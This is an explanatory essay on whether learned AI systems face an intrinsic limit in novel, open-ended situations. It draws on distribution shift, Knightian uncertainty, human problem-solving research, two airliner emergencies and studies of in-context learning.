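# Whether learned systems face an intrinsic limit in handling novel, open-ended situations

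## What does the question mean, and what would count as an intrinsic limit?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters, which are numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted on data or by trial and reward. In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. Learned systems include language models, image classifiers and much of the software that steers driverless cars. They learn from a finite set of past cases, but the world they are used in keeps changing. Some researchers expect that more data, or a better way of learning from it, will let these systems cope with situations unlike any they have encountered. Others think the method itself has an intrinsic limit, meaning one that more data, computing power, memory or training time would not remove.

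### Training and generalisation

A program learning to recognise pedestrians receives a photograph and outputs a guess. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong the guess is, and the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly to lower the score. After very many such steps, the guesses become good. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a numerical reward instead of being given right answers, and the procedure makes rewarded actions more likely. Either way, the examples come from some range of cases, each with its own frequency, and this range is called the training distribution. If a firm records all its driving in Phoenix, its training distribution will include a lot of sunshine and almost no snow.

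Suppose a program f is trained on examples from a distribution P, with a loss ℓ. Training lowers the average loss on those examples. If the examples are independent and there are enough of them for the program's flexibility, statistical theory shows that this average is close to E_P[ℓ(f)], the expected loss on new cases from P. If the cases that arise in use come from another distribution Q, the relevant quantity is E_Q[ℓ(f)], and a low expected loss under P does not by itself guarantee a low one under Q.

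A case is out-of-distribution when P would never, or almost never, produce it. Such a case can look ordinary. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that learns to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. It then meets a new variety whose measurements combine those of familiar kinds. The program classifies it by the known mushrooms with the closest measurements, whereas a prudent forager would leave it alone.

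Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from those already encountered. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes two kinds. System-centric generalisation requires only that the situation be new to the system. Developer-aware generalisation requires that it also be new to the system's developers, since they may have built their own knowledge into the program. If a self-driving car handles its first flood because an engineer foresaw floods and wrote a rule for them, it has generalised only in the system-centric sense.

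Chollet also grades generalisation by reach. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game shows no generalisation, because nothing in the game is uncertain. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system's makers could not have foreseen, across a whole field such as driving. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. In 2019 he found extreme generalisation only in living things, and he called even human generality limited because it covers only tasks within human experience.

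A finite set of examples doesn't determine what to do with a new case. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles the last, and with 14 if the steps grow by two. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one continuation over another that fits the examples equally well. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) trained two common kinds of learner on points from a regular pattern with a wide gap in it. Both had a mean squared error of about 0.01 outside the gap, but inside it the error rose to about 0.42 for a method that combines many decision trees and to 0.29 for a small neural network. The researchers expect that symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula, would fill the gap correctly, but its search becomes computationally impossible as the number of input dimensions grows. Although this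 is only one toy problem, it shows how much can depend on the bias when the data stay the same.

### A scale of novelty

Every situation is new in some sense, so "novelty" needs a narrower meaning. Here it means a difference between the present situation and past experience that makes a previously sound expectation or strategy fail. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives a borderline example in which an agent's model of the world gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km, but the agent meets one that flies 51 km. The model is wrong, but the agent will probably act no worse. The literature calls such differences nuisance novelty. Novelty is also relative to an agent, as *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) stresses, because agents differ in what they already know.

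Consider a driver who learned in one city and has never left it.

| What the driver meets | What has changed | Which expectation fails |
|---|---|---|
| A new street | The layout | None of importance |
| First snow | How the car responds to brake and wheel | How early to brake, where the lane ends |
| Traffic on the other side of the road | One rule, with nearly everything else intact | Where to look and where to turn; old habits now mislead |
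| A junction with every light dark | The signal that told everyone who goes first is missing | That other drivers will wait their turn without negotiation |
| A kind of vehicle that did not exist before | The list of things a road can contain | How it moves, what it will do, who gives way |

The new street requires only local generalisation. The other rows require broad generalisation, and a driver who had to steer a ship would need something closer to extreme generalisation. The rows are ordered by how much of the driver's picture of the road has to change, not by danger. Snow may well kill more people than dark junctions do, especially since drivers cannot always perceive a change in the world. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) counts a state of the world as novel when its distance from every state in the agent's experience exceeds a threshold, and treats separately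 whether the agent's observations also differ. Black ice that looks like wet asphalt is a novel state of the world that produces a familiar observation. Other scales classify novelty by which part of the world changes. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests for physical reasoning, uses eight levels from a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events.

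The dark junction became a real case in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also ask a human for confirmation before it proceeds, and with so many junctions dark at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. A single dark junction was hardly novel to these cars, but the system seems to have failed because Waymo expected requests from the whole fleet to come a few at a time, as they had in smaller outages.

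### Open-ended environments and Knightian uncertainty

An open-ended environment keeps producing new kinds of situation, so no list made in advance is complete. Road traffic is open-ended because people keep creating new vehicles, laws and habits. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but it is not open-ended because its fixed rules determine every kind of situation that can arise.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the idea exact. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be aircraft designs, scientific papers or strategies in a game, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let E[ℓ(t, T)] be the observer's expected error about the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

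- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. For an observer who stopped learning at t, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer look at the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and later pictures are then no less predictable than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the set to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, the surprises continue, but learnability fails because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who observes it and for how long. A machine that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a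 mouse could not learn from the designs, and a far more knowledgeable alien might find nothing new in them. As an example of the effect of time, Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, whose behaviour stopped yielding much novelty after about a month of training.

Their definition concerns systems that create things, but it also applies to environments. For example, traffic can be the system and the driver the observer. When an environment can't be learned, as with the switched television, experience helps nobody, so a learned system is no worse off than any other observer. The dispute is therefore mostly about environments that some observer, usually a person, can learn, and whether a trained program can learn them too.

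In economics, Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) drew a relevant distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from statistics. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many will, so it can pool the houses and turn the losses into a regular cost. Under uncertainty, the situation is too nearly unique to belong to such a group. Knight granted that people still attach odds to their hunches, and that the difference does not affect conduct when a single decision is taken by itself.

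Later writers such as Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" mainly for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Probabilities cannot be assigned in such cases because the possibilities are not all known. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argue that to identify the probability of inventing the wheel is already to invent it. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. The driver's case illustrates the disagreement. Weather records give odds for snow, but it is hard to say what record could have given odds for a type of vehicle that nobody had conceived.

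Games offer a cleaner example. Samothrakis and colleagues point out that practice removes a player's doubt about what a move is worth, and that dice are random but have known odds. If a rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop mid-game, the player faces uncertainty that practice has not removed and that has no known odds. Hughes and colleagues connect this with their own definition when they say, by their own admission "somewhat imprecisely", that an open-ended system induces Knightian uncertainty in a learning observer.

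### Four readings of "intrinsic limit"

People who assert or deny an intrinsic limit may have quite different claims in mind.

The widest possible limit would apply to any agent, including humans. If no finite being can prepare for everything that happens in an open world, the useful comparison is between human and machine failure rates. A limit on algorithms would apply to every computer program, so changing the software would not help, and humans would escape it only if human thinking is not computation. A limit on learning from data would not apply to programs that rely on hand-written knowledge or logical deduction, so engineers would have reason to build such programs or combine them with learned ones. The narrowest limit would apply to one training method, such as one that freezes the parameters when training ends, and engineers could avoid it by changing the method.

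A limit on all agents would also apply to every algorithm, and so on down to a single recipe, but a limit on one recipe would not imply a broader limit. If one person reliably copes with some kind of situation, that disproves a limit on all agents for that kind. Any limit that remains once a learned system copes with it can apply only to other recipes.

Authors who sound equally sceptical can disagree about whether the limit is intrinsic. Samothrakis and colleagues argue that the world changes in too many unexpected ways for statistical reasoning to serve as the core of AI, which comes close to claiming a limit on learning from data. Lehman and colleagues direct their criticism at current training methods, which they argue ignore Knightian uncertainty, and say they are not sceptics of algorithmic intelligence.

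A shortage, unlike all of these, is a limit that would go away with more or better data, computing power, memory, tools or training time. It can be hard to distinguish from the others in practice. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model trained passively on a fixed body of human data will become open-ended, but they concede that any future superhuman system will have consumed some total quantity of data, so a sufficient dataset must be possible in principle. They claim that nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance, which is a practical obstacle, even if an enormous one, and not an impossibility.

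A failure observed today usually fits several of these explanations. Waymo treated the blackout failure as a shortage of information and began sending its cars an update that supplies information about outages. A critic of the recipe can answer that the cars should have been able to work out for themselves that day that a whole district had lost power. Someone who doubts learning from data in general will expect the update to help with power cuts but not with the next surprise, and can point to the flooded streets that stopped several Waymo cars in November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Many human drivers were also stuck in the blackout's gridlock, police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home, which is consistent with a limit on any agent.

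In its strongest form, the question is whether a system can learn anything from a finite past that is general enough to work in a future that keeps adding new kinds of situation. The sceptic's best argument is that training shapes a system only through cases that have occurred, and an open-ended environment will always produce cases whose decisive features appeared in none of them. Training never favoured the right response to these new cases over the wrong one, so success depends on a lucky inductive bias, and adding more past cases only delays the problem.

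The strongest opposing argument is that training can instil methods for finding responses rather than the responses themselves. A system could learn to notice that an expectation has failed, try something, infer the new rule and check it. Knight himself thought that a finite intelligence can manage an endlessly varied world because the variety comes from combinations of a limited number of properties, which stay fairly constant. If that is also true of future situations, methods learned on old cases can keep working on new ones. People, whose experience is also finite, are evidence that some physical system can learn such methods.

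## How do people cope with situations they have never met?

People bring expectations to a new situation. When those expectations fail, they can try something and watch what happens, borrow a solution from another problem, fall back on a crude rule, or ask someone. Psychologists have mostly studied these abilities one at a time, and they disagree about which contributes most. The disagreement matters whenever learned systems are judged against people. An adult who works out an unfamiliar game in two minutes has had decades of preparation, and it is not obvious how much of the success comes from what they did in those two minutes.

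### Expectations that come early

Developmental psychologists use the term core knowledge for a few expectations that appear in the first months of life, before anyone could have taught them. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) summarises evidence that two-month-old infants expect an object to move as a connected, bounded whole. Other early expectations concern agents and number. In *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach* (1998), Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy, as if they had expected the person to want the same thing. In *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992), Karen Wynn put one doll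 and then another behind a screen while five-month-olds watched. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. Looking time is an indirect measure, and psychologists still argue about how much infants understand.

Dubey and colleagues measured how much expectations about objects help adults. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, and they told players nothing about the goal. They then made versions with the same structure, reward and shortest route, but each removed or contradicted something players would normally rely on. A different group of 120 people played each version.

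| Version of the game | What players can no longer rely on | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing removed | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | How to use a familiar object | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of pictures | What each object is for | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with ladder-like and platform-like textures | Where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
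| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | What each object is for, with false hints added | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled space, and every platform and ladder different | That things which look alike behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, most of them decoys | Which things are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All object cues hidden together | All visual knowledge of objects | about 20 | about 40 |

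Players lost more time when they could not tell which things were objects than when they could see the objects but did not know what they were for. The knowledge that mattered more to players is roughly the knowledge that infants acquire earlier. They have some notion of an object at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they do not recognise individual objects quickly, or tell a step from a cliff, until about eighteen months.

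To test whether the altered games were just harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning program a smaller game with the same kinds of disguise. The program was slow on every version, needing about 4 million actions on a game that people finished in about 3,000. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the walkable surfaces made it no slower. It needed nearly twice as many actions only when similar things stopped looking alike, which the researchers attribute to an assumption of visual similarity built into its type of neural network.

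With all the object cues hidden, people moved almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep players going. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the 20-minute average leaves out those who quit, it understates the difficulty. These players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the figure left, so they began with more knowledge than a learner that starts from nothing.

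People were therefore fast at the original game in large part because it matched what they already knew, and a designer who draws a key and a door has arranged that match in advance. When a game doesn't match what players know, their knowledge can hurt them. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, and hid rewards in the empty space around them. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that acted at random collected almost four times as much reward.

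### Finding the rules by experiment

Early expectations leave gaps, and people fill them by acting. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz, in *Serious Fun* (2007), showed preschool children a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. Some children saw the levers move only together, so they could not tell which lever raised which toy. When a new toy was available, these children tended to keep playing with the box, whereas children who had seen each lever work separately preferred the new toy. Such play helps a child form a causal model, a picture of what causes what, which the child can use to predict the result of an action nobody has tried.

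Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, studied how adults learn unfamiliar video games. They started from 27 simple games and varied the objects, the rules and the conditions for winning to make 90. Three hundred people played six games each. They knew only which keys they could press and that they should try to figure out how each game worked. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours varied at random from player to player, so players couldn't tell what an object was from how it looked. People still typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

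The researchers compared them with EMPA, a program that builds and tests theories. A theory θ is a short list of rules which states how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. EMPA scores theories by Bayes's rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here s is the sequence of game states so far and a is the sequence of actions. The first factor on the right is the probability of those states given the theory and the actions, and the second is the theory's initial probability, which EMPA sets equal for all theories. Suppose the player's block touches a blue block and the blue one disappears. Theories in which blue blocks are walls lose almost all their probability, while theories in which the player destroys or collects them gain. EMPA then uses the most probable theory to simulate possible moves and choose among them. Its goals include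 winning and bringing together kinds of object that it has not yet observed in contact, because those collisions are the most informative.

Tsividis and colleagues defined learning efficiency as the share of a game's levels that a player won, multiplied by the number of levels won per step. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency, above or below, on 79 of the 90 games. That range is wide, but DDQN, a widely known deep reinforcement-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. EMPA also played more like people did. Both touched deadly objects only a handful of times before avoiding them, while DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times. When the researchers replaced EMPA's directed exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly in games that require many steps before any reward.

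This makes it plausible that people learn by testing theories, though a program can match human speed without working as people do. For games with ten kinds of object, EMPA has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories, but they all describe the same sort of world, in which objects affect each other only by contact and a game ends when the count of some object reaches zero. No amount of evidence would lead EMPA to a rule outside that set. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, so it never has to find the objects, and losing the ability to do that hurt the performance of Dubey's players most. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

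### Analogies, rules of thumb and expert recognition

When people lack the time to experiment or can't risk a mistake, they can draw on a situation they already understand. An analogy applies the relations in one situation to another whose parts look different. People find it much harder to notice a distant analogy than to apply one. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads. Most of them solved the medical problem once the experimenters suggested using the story, but without that suggestion most failed to connect the two.

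Gerd Gigerenzer's research concerns rules of thumb, or heuristics, that deliberately ignore information. One of them, take-the-best, can judge which of two cities is larger. It checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is a capital or has a top-division football team, stops at the first clue that separates the cities, and disregards the rest. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested it on German cities in a computer simulation, and it was at least as accurate as statistical methods that weighed all the clues. The explanation is a standard result about prediction from samples:

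expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average because its form is wrong, and variance is the error it makes because its estimates change from one sample to the next. A simple rule may have more bias, but its variance is low because it has little to estimate, so its total error can be smaller when data are scarce. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found an extreme case in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), where none of 14 methods for calculating the best investment portfolio consistently beat splitting the money equally. They estimated that with 25 assets, the classic method would need about 3,000 months of data to do better than an equal split.

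Simple rules are attractive in an open-ended environment because a method fitted closely to the past can lose more accuracy when the future differs. But some changes can make simple rules fail too. Take-the-best depends on the order of its clues, and it includes no check for whether that order is still right. Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic is rational only in an environment that suits it, so a person in a new situation still has to judge which rule fits.

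Experts under time pressure seem to make that judgement by recognition. Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents for the research behind *Sources of Power* (1998) and found that they rarely compared options side by side. In his model of recognition-primed decision, the expert recognises a familiar type of situation and thinks of an action that suits it. The expert then imagines taking that action and either carries it out, adjusts it or moves on to the next. One commander had to rescue a woman who had fallen or jumped from a motorway bridge and landed on the metal supports of a road sign. He imagined lifting her with two types of harness, saw how each would go wrong, and then thought of a ladder belt, which worked.

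Experts can also recognize when a case does not fit a familiar type. Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had too little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet, so he ordered everyone out. The floor soon collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He had noticed that the fire was not behaving as he expected before he could explain why. Such stories probably make intuition look better than it is, because they come from people looking back on incidents they survived. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a critic of intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had practice with feedback. Truly new situations often do not meet these conditions.

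### Learning from other people

People can cope with a situation they have never met by learning from someone who has. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans live in so many environments mainly because they copy one another, and that individual intelligence plays a smaller part than we like to think. His evidence includes expeditions whose members were capable and motivated but struggled in unfamiliar environments. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha lived well. The explorers knew that the Yandruwandha ate a fern called nardoo, and they ate a lot of it themselves, but they missed the preparation steps that make it safe. They weakened and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

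Nobody could easily have reasoned out those steps, since the poison works slowly and the meal fills the stomach. Henrich argues that a group can gather useful practices over generations without any member understanding why they work. Comparisons with apes give some support to his emphasis on copying. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues found that children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from a demonstration. Video games show the effect on a smaller scale. Tsividis and colleagues note that people learn a game more efficiently by watching an experienced player or reading the instructions than by playing alone.

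Copying helps less when nobody has met the situation before, and teaching can also discourage people from exploring. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz and colleagues gave children a toy with several hidden functions. Children who saw a teacher demonstrate one function explored less and discovered fewer of the others than children who saw it activated apparently by accident.

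### When experience gets in the way

Abraham Luchins studied this kind of narrowing in a famous 1942 experiment. Participants have three jars of known size and must measure out a given amount of water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems that the same method solves, they get one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. People who have practised the method tend to use it again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20) and miss the simpler solution, 23 − 3 = 20.

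The habit is arguably a sensible way to avoid searching when it only slows people by a few seconds, as in that problem, but not when it gives the wrong answer. This happens in another problem in the series, which *Mind the Trap* lists with the other two. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, the pattern gives 9, but the answer is 14 − 8. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people with the earlier practice take longer over problems where the routine fails, or do not solve them at all. Recordings of people thinking aloud show that they keep starting with the wrong jar even while they are looking for another way. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, which used another task, concluded instead that people can detect the shortcut but are unwilling to explore it because of how they understand the problem. It also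 suggests that schooling in fixed rules makes this worse, but this has not yet been tested.

Familiar objects can have a similar effect, which psychologists call functional fixedness. *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* describes a problem, published by Karl Duncker in 1935, in which people must fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. They can empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it, but most find this very hard. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* gives the usual explanation that people who see the box holding tacks think of it as a container and do not consider using it as a shelf.

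### Two emergencies in flight

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move any of the surfaces that steer an aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) records that the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had thought the loss of all three systems so unlikely that no procedure for it existed. The closest exercise in the crew's training left one hydraulic system working.

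The aircraft was descending in a right turn when the captain reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings began to level. From then on, the crew steered with the two remaining engines. An off-duty instructor on that type of aircraft, travelling as a passenger, offered to help and took over the throttles, one in each hand. The nose rose and fell about once a minute, and a change of thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so he had to adjust the throttles well in advance. For the landing, he drew on his experience of approaches without flaps, which had taught him to control the descent with engine power. About 44 minutes after the engine failed, the aircraft reached the runway at Sioux City, dropped a wing and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

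The NTSB credited the pilots' teamwork, a skill the airline had been training its crews in for a decade. It also had other pilots try the landing in a simulator. They could control speed, direction or touchdown point separately but almost never all at once, and the investigators concluded that nobody could be taught to land this way safely. The crew had improvised a way to fly the aircraft, but landing it also depended on luck.

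Air France Flight 447 faced a milder fault high over the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009. The French investigation's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, and the autopilot switched itself off. A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, but neither co-pilot called for it, and neither had practised it at high altitude. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned after a minute and a half and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half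 minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The BEA says the pilot may have been relying on a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, memorised from the stall procedure for take-off. If so, he made the water-jar mistake by applying a rule that was correct in another phase of flight. Trial and error also misled him. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected their readings of the wing's angle to the airflow and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose, the right response, made the readings valid and set the warning off again, and at least twice he reacted by pulling the nose back up. He was not unusually careless for a pilot. In the earlier losses of airspeed readings at cruising height that the BEA studied, no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant.

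The United crew faced a far more novel situation than the Air France crew and coped better, so the amount of novelty does not explain the difference. But the United pilots had ten times as long, and they could see from gauges at zero what they had lost. The Air France pilots received a stream of messages, none of which identified the fault. The two accidents differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive.

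### Whose success is it?

Much of human success could come from general reasoning, an ability to work out the rules of almost anything. The players in the 90 games had no pictures to guide them and still found the rules quickly. People also recover fast when a deeply practised expectation turns out to be false. In two other versions of Dubey's game, the arrow keys worked in reverse or things fell sideways, and each change raised the average time only from 1.8 minutes to about 3. The United pilots had no innate knowledge of how to steer an airliner with its throttles, and had to work it out from what they knew about engines and wings.

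Those who attribute people's success to the fit between their expectations and the world can answer that reasoning depends on that fit. Adults finished the original game in under two minutes, but similar adults, presumably just as intelligent, needed about twenty when the object cues were gone. Even in the 90 games, objects stood out clearly and obeyed consistent rules. On this view, people seem generally capable because they mostly face situations that other people designed, or that resemble those in which their expectations developed. When that resemblance is misleading, their expectations can lead them to make mistakes, as with the robot and the princess, the water jars and perhaps Flight 447.

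Henrich would give the group most of the credit, since even the United pilots learned what they knew about engines and wings from others. His argument is most persuasive for survival in a strange environment, where no individual has time to make all the necessary discoveries. It explains less about the laboratory games, which people played alone, though they had spent their lives learning from their culture. Having others to rely on also does not guarantee success. Flight 447 had three qualified pilots, and the BEA describes how their failure to understand the situation and the collapse of their cooperation worsened each other. The crew of Flight 232 consulted United's maintenance experts by radio but got no useful guidance.

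No experiment has measured how much expectations, reasoning and other people each contribute. Their contributions may not be separable, because expectations narrow the search that reasoning carries out, and many expectations come from other people. The evidence does suggest that people learn the games quickly mostly because their expectations fit them, and that reasoning matters more once an expectation has failed. On this evidence, people are only a partial counterexample to the claim that all agents face an intrinsic limit. They reliably learn new games whose objects they can pick out, so no such limit applies there, but they do not reliably land an airliner without hydraulics or abandon a habit that has just stopped working.

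## How can a trained system learn something new after training?

The people who played the 90 unfamiliar games could learn from every move. A released language model usually cannot learn this way because developers freeze its parameters before anyone uses it (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*). Such a system can still acquire something new in several ways, which differ mainly in where the new information is kept.

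| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Only the input | Until the information drops out of the input | Input has a maximum length |
| Test-time training | Some parameters, during use | Often one task or one stream of input | The system must find something to train on |
| Notes, memory and tools | Files and programs outside the model | Until someone deletes them | The model has to find and interpret them |
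| Continued training | The parameters | Until later training overwrites it | Forgetting and loss of plasticity |

Meta-learning prepares a system for the first route by training it on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones.

### Inferring a rule from the input

A language model's output depends on its parameters and on the text it receives. If the text includes five invented words and their translations, the model can often use them correctly in the next sentence, even though its parameters have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that calculates each output by weighing everything earlier in the input, so earlier examples can change how the model processes later text.

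In the simplest case of such inference, the system starts with a short list of possible rules. Suppose a box has a lamp and three switches, and each switch either lights the lamp or is dead. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, each with a probability of 1/8. If the first switch lights the lamp, the system can eliminate the four rules in which that switch is dead, and the other four then have a probability of 1/4 each. Trying the second switch leaves two rules, and trying the third leaves one. In general, if each experiment halves the list, finding the right rule among N takes log₂ N experiments, or about 20 for a million rules.

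Now suppose the observations are noisy. A working switch lights the lamp on 90% of presses, and the lamp also comes on by itself in 10% of presses of a dead switch. The learner needs more presses, but Bayes's rule will still lead it to the right answer if that answer is on the list. Suppose, however, that the third switch works only while a hidden fan is running, so it lights the lamp on 60% of presses. None of the eight rules includes a fan. Each time the lamp lights, the odds that the switch is a normal working one are multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each time it stays dark they are divided by 9. After 50 presses, with 30 successes and 20 failures, the odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The learner is practically certain of a false rule and will keep expecting the lamp to light on 90% of presses.

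Statisticians measure how bad a wrong rule is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of each outcome and q(x) is the probability the rule gives it. The divergence is 0.31 for "works" and 0.75 for "dead", so "works" is closer to the truth. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general result that when a finite list of rules omits the true one, belief concentrates on the rule with the smallest divergence as evidence accumulates. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) credits this result to a 1966 paper by Berk, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends it to infinite families of hypotheses.

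Without noise, the first inconsistent press would have contradicted all eight rules and shown that the list was incomplete. With noise, the learner can attribute every failure to chance. It could still discover the problem by checking whether its most probable rule predicts well, since 60% is far below 90%. Bayes's rule doesn't include that check, because it only compares the listed rules with each other.

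### Whether trained networks stay on their list

A transformer's training tasks could act as such a list. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the best possible strategy for the training objective is to interpret every input as one of the training tasks. Trained networks still sometimes succeed on other tasks, which that strategy would seem to rule out.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict weighted sums of eight numbers. Each task used a different hidden set of eight weights, and the input showed up to 16 examples of eight numbers with their weighted sum plus some noise. When training included up to about 64 sets of weights, the network behaved like a Bayesian learner that assumes no other sets exist. With more sets,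 its predictions began to differ from that learner's. The effect of further training changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 sets. Below it, more training on the same sets made the network behave more like the Bayesian learner, but above it, more training improved its predictions for sets it had never encountered. Its accuracy on these came close to that of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is optimal when the weights can take any values.

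To do this, the network had to fall slightly short of its training objective, because performing perfectly on the training tasks would have meant sticking to the list. The ability therefore seems rather precarious. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* describes a simpler kind of learner, kernel regression. Its error on new tasks first falls as the training sample grows, then rises as the learner memorises the training tasks.

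The new tasks in these experiments came from all directions around the old ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region out of training. They represented each task as a direction in ten dimensions and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. An ideal Bayesian learner that assumed every task lay within this range could at best pick the nearest direction inside it. But once the angle reached about 120°, the transformers did equally well in every direction, including those nearly opposite the fixed one.

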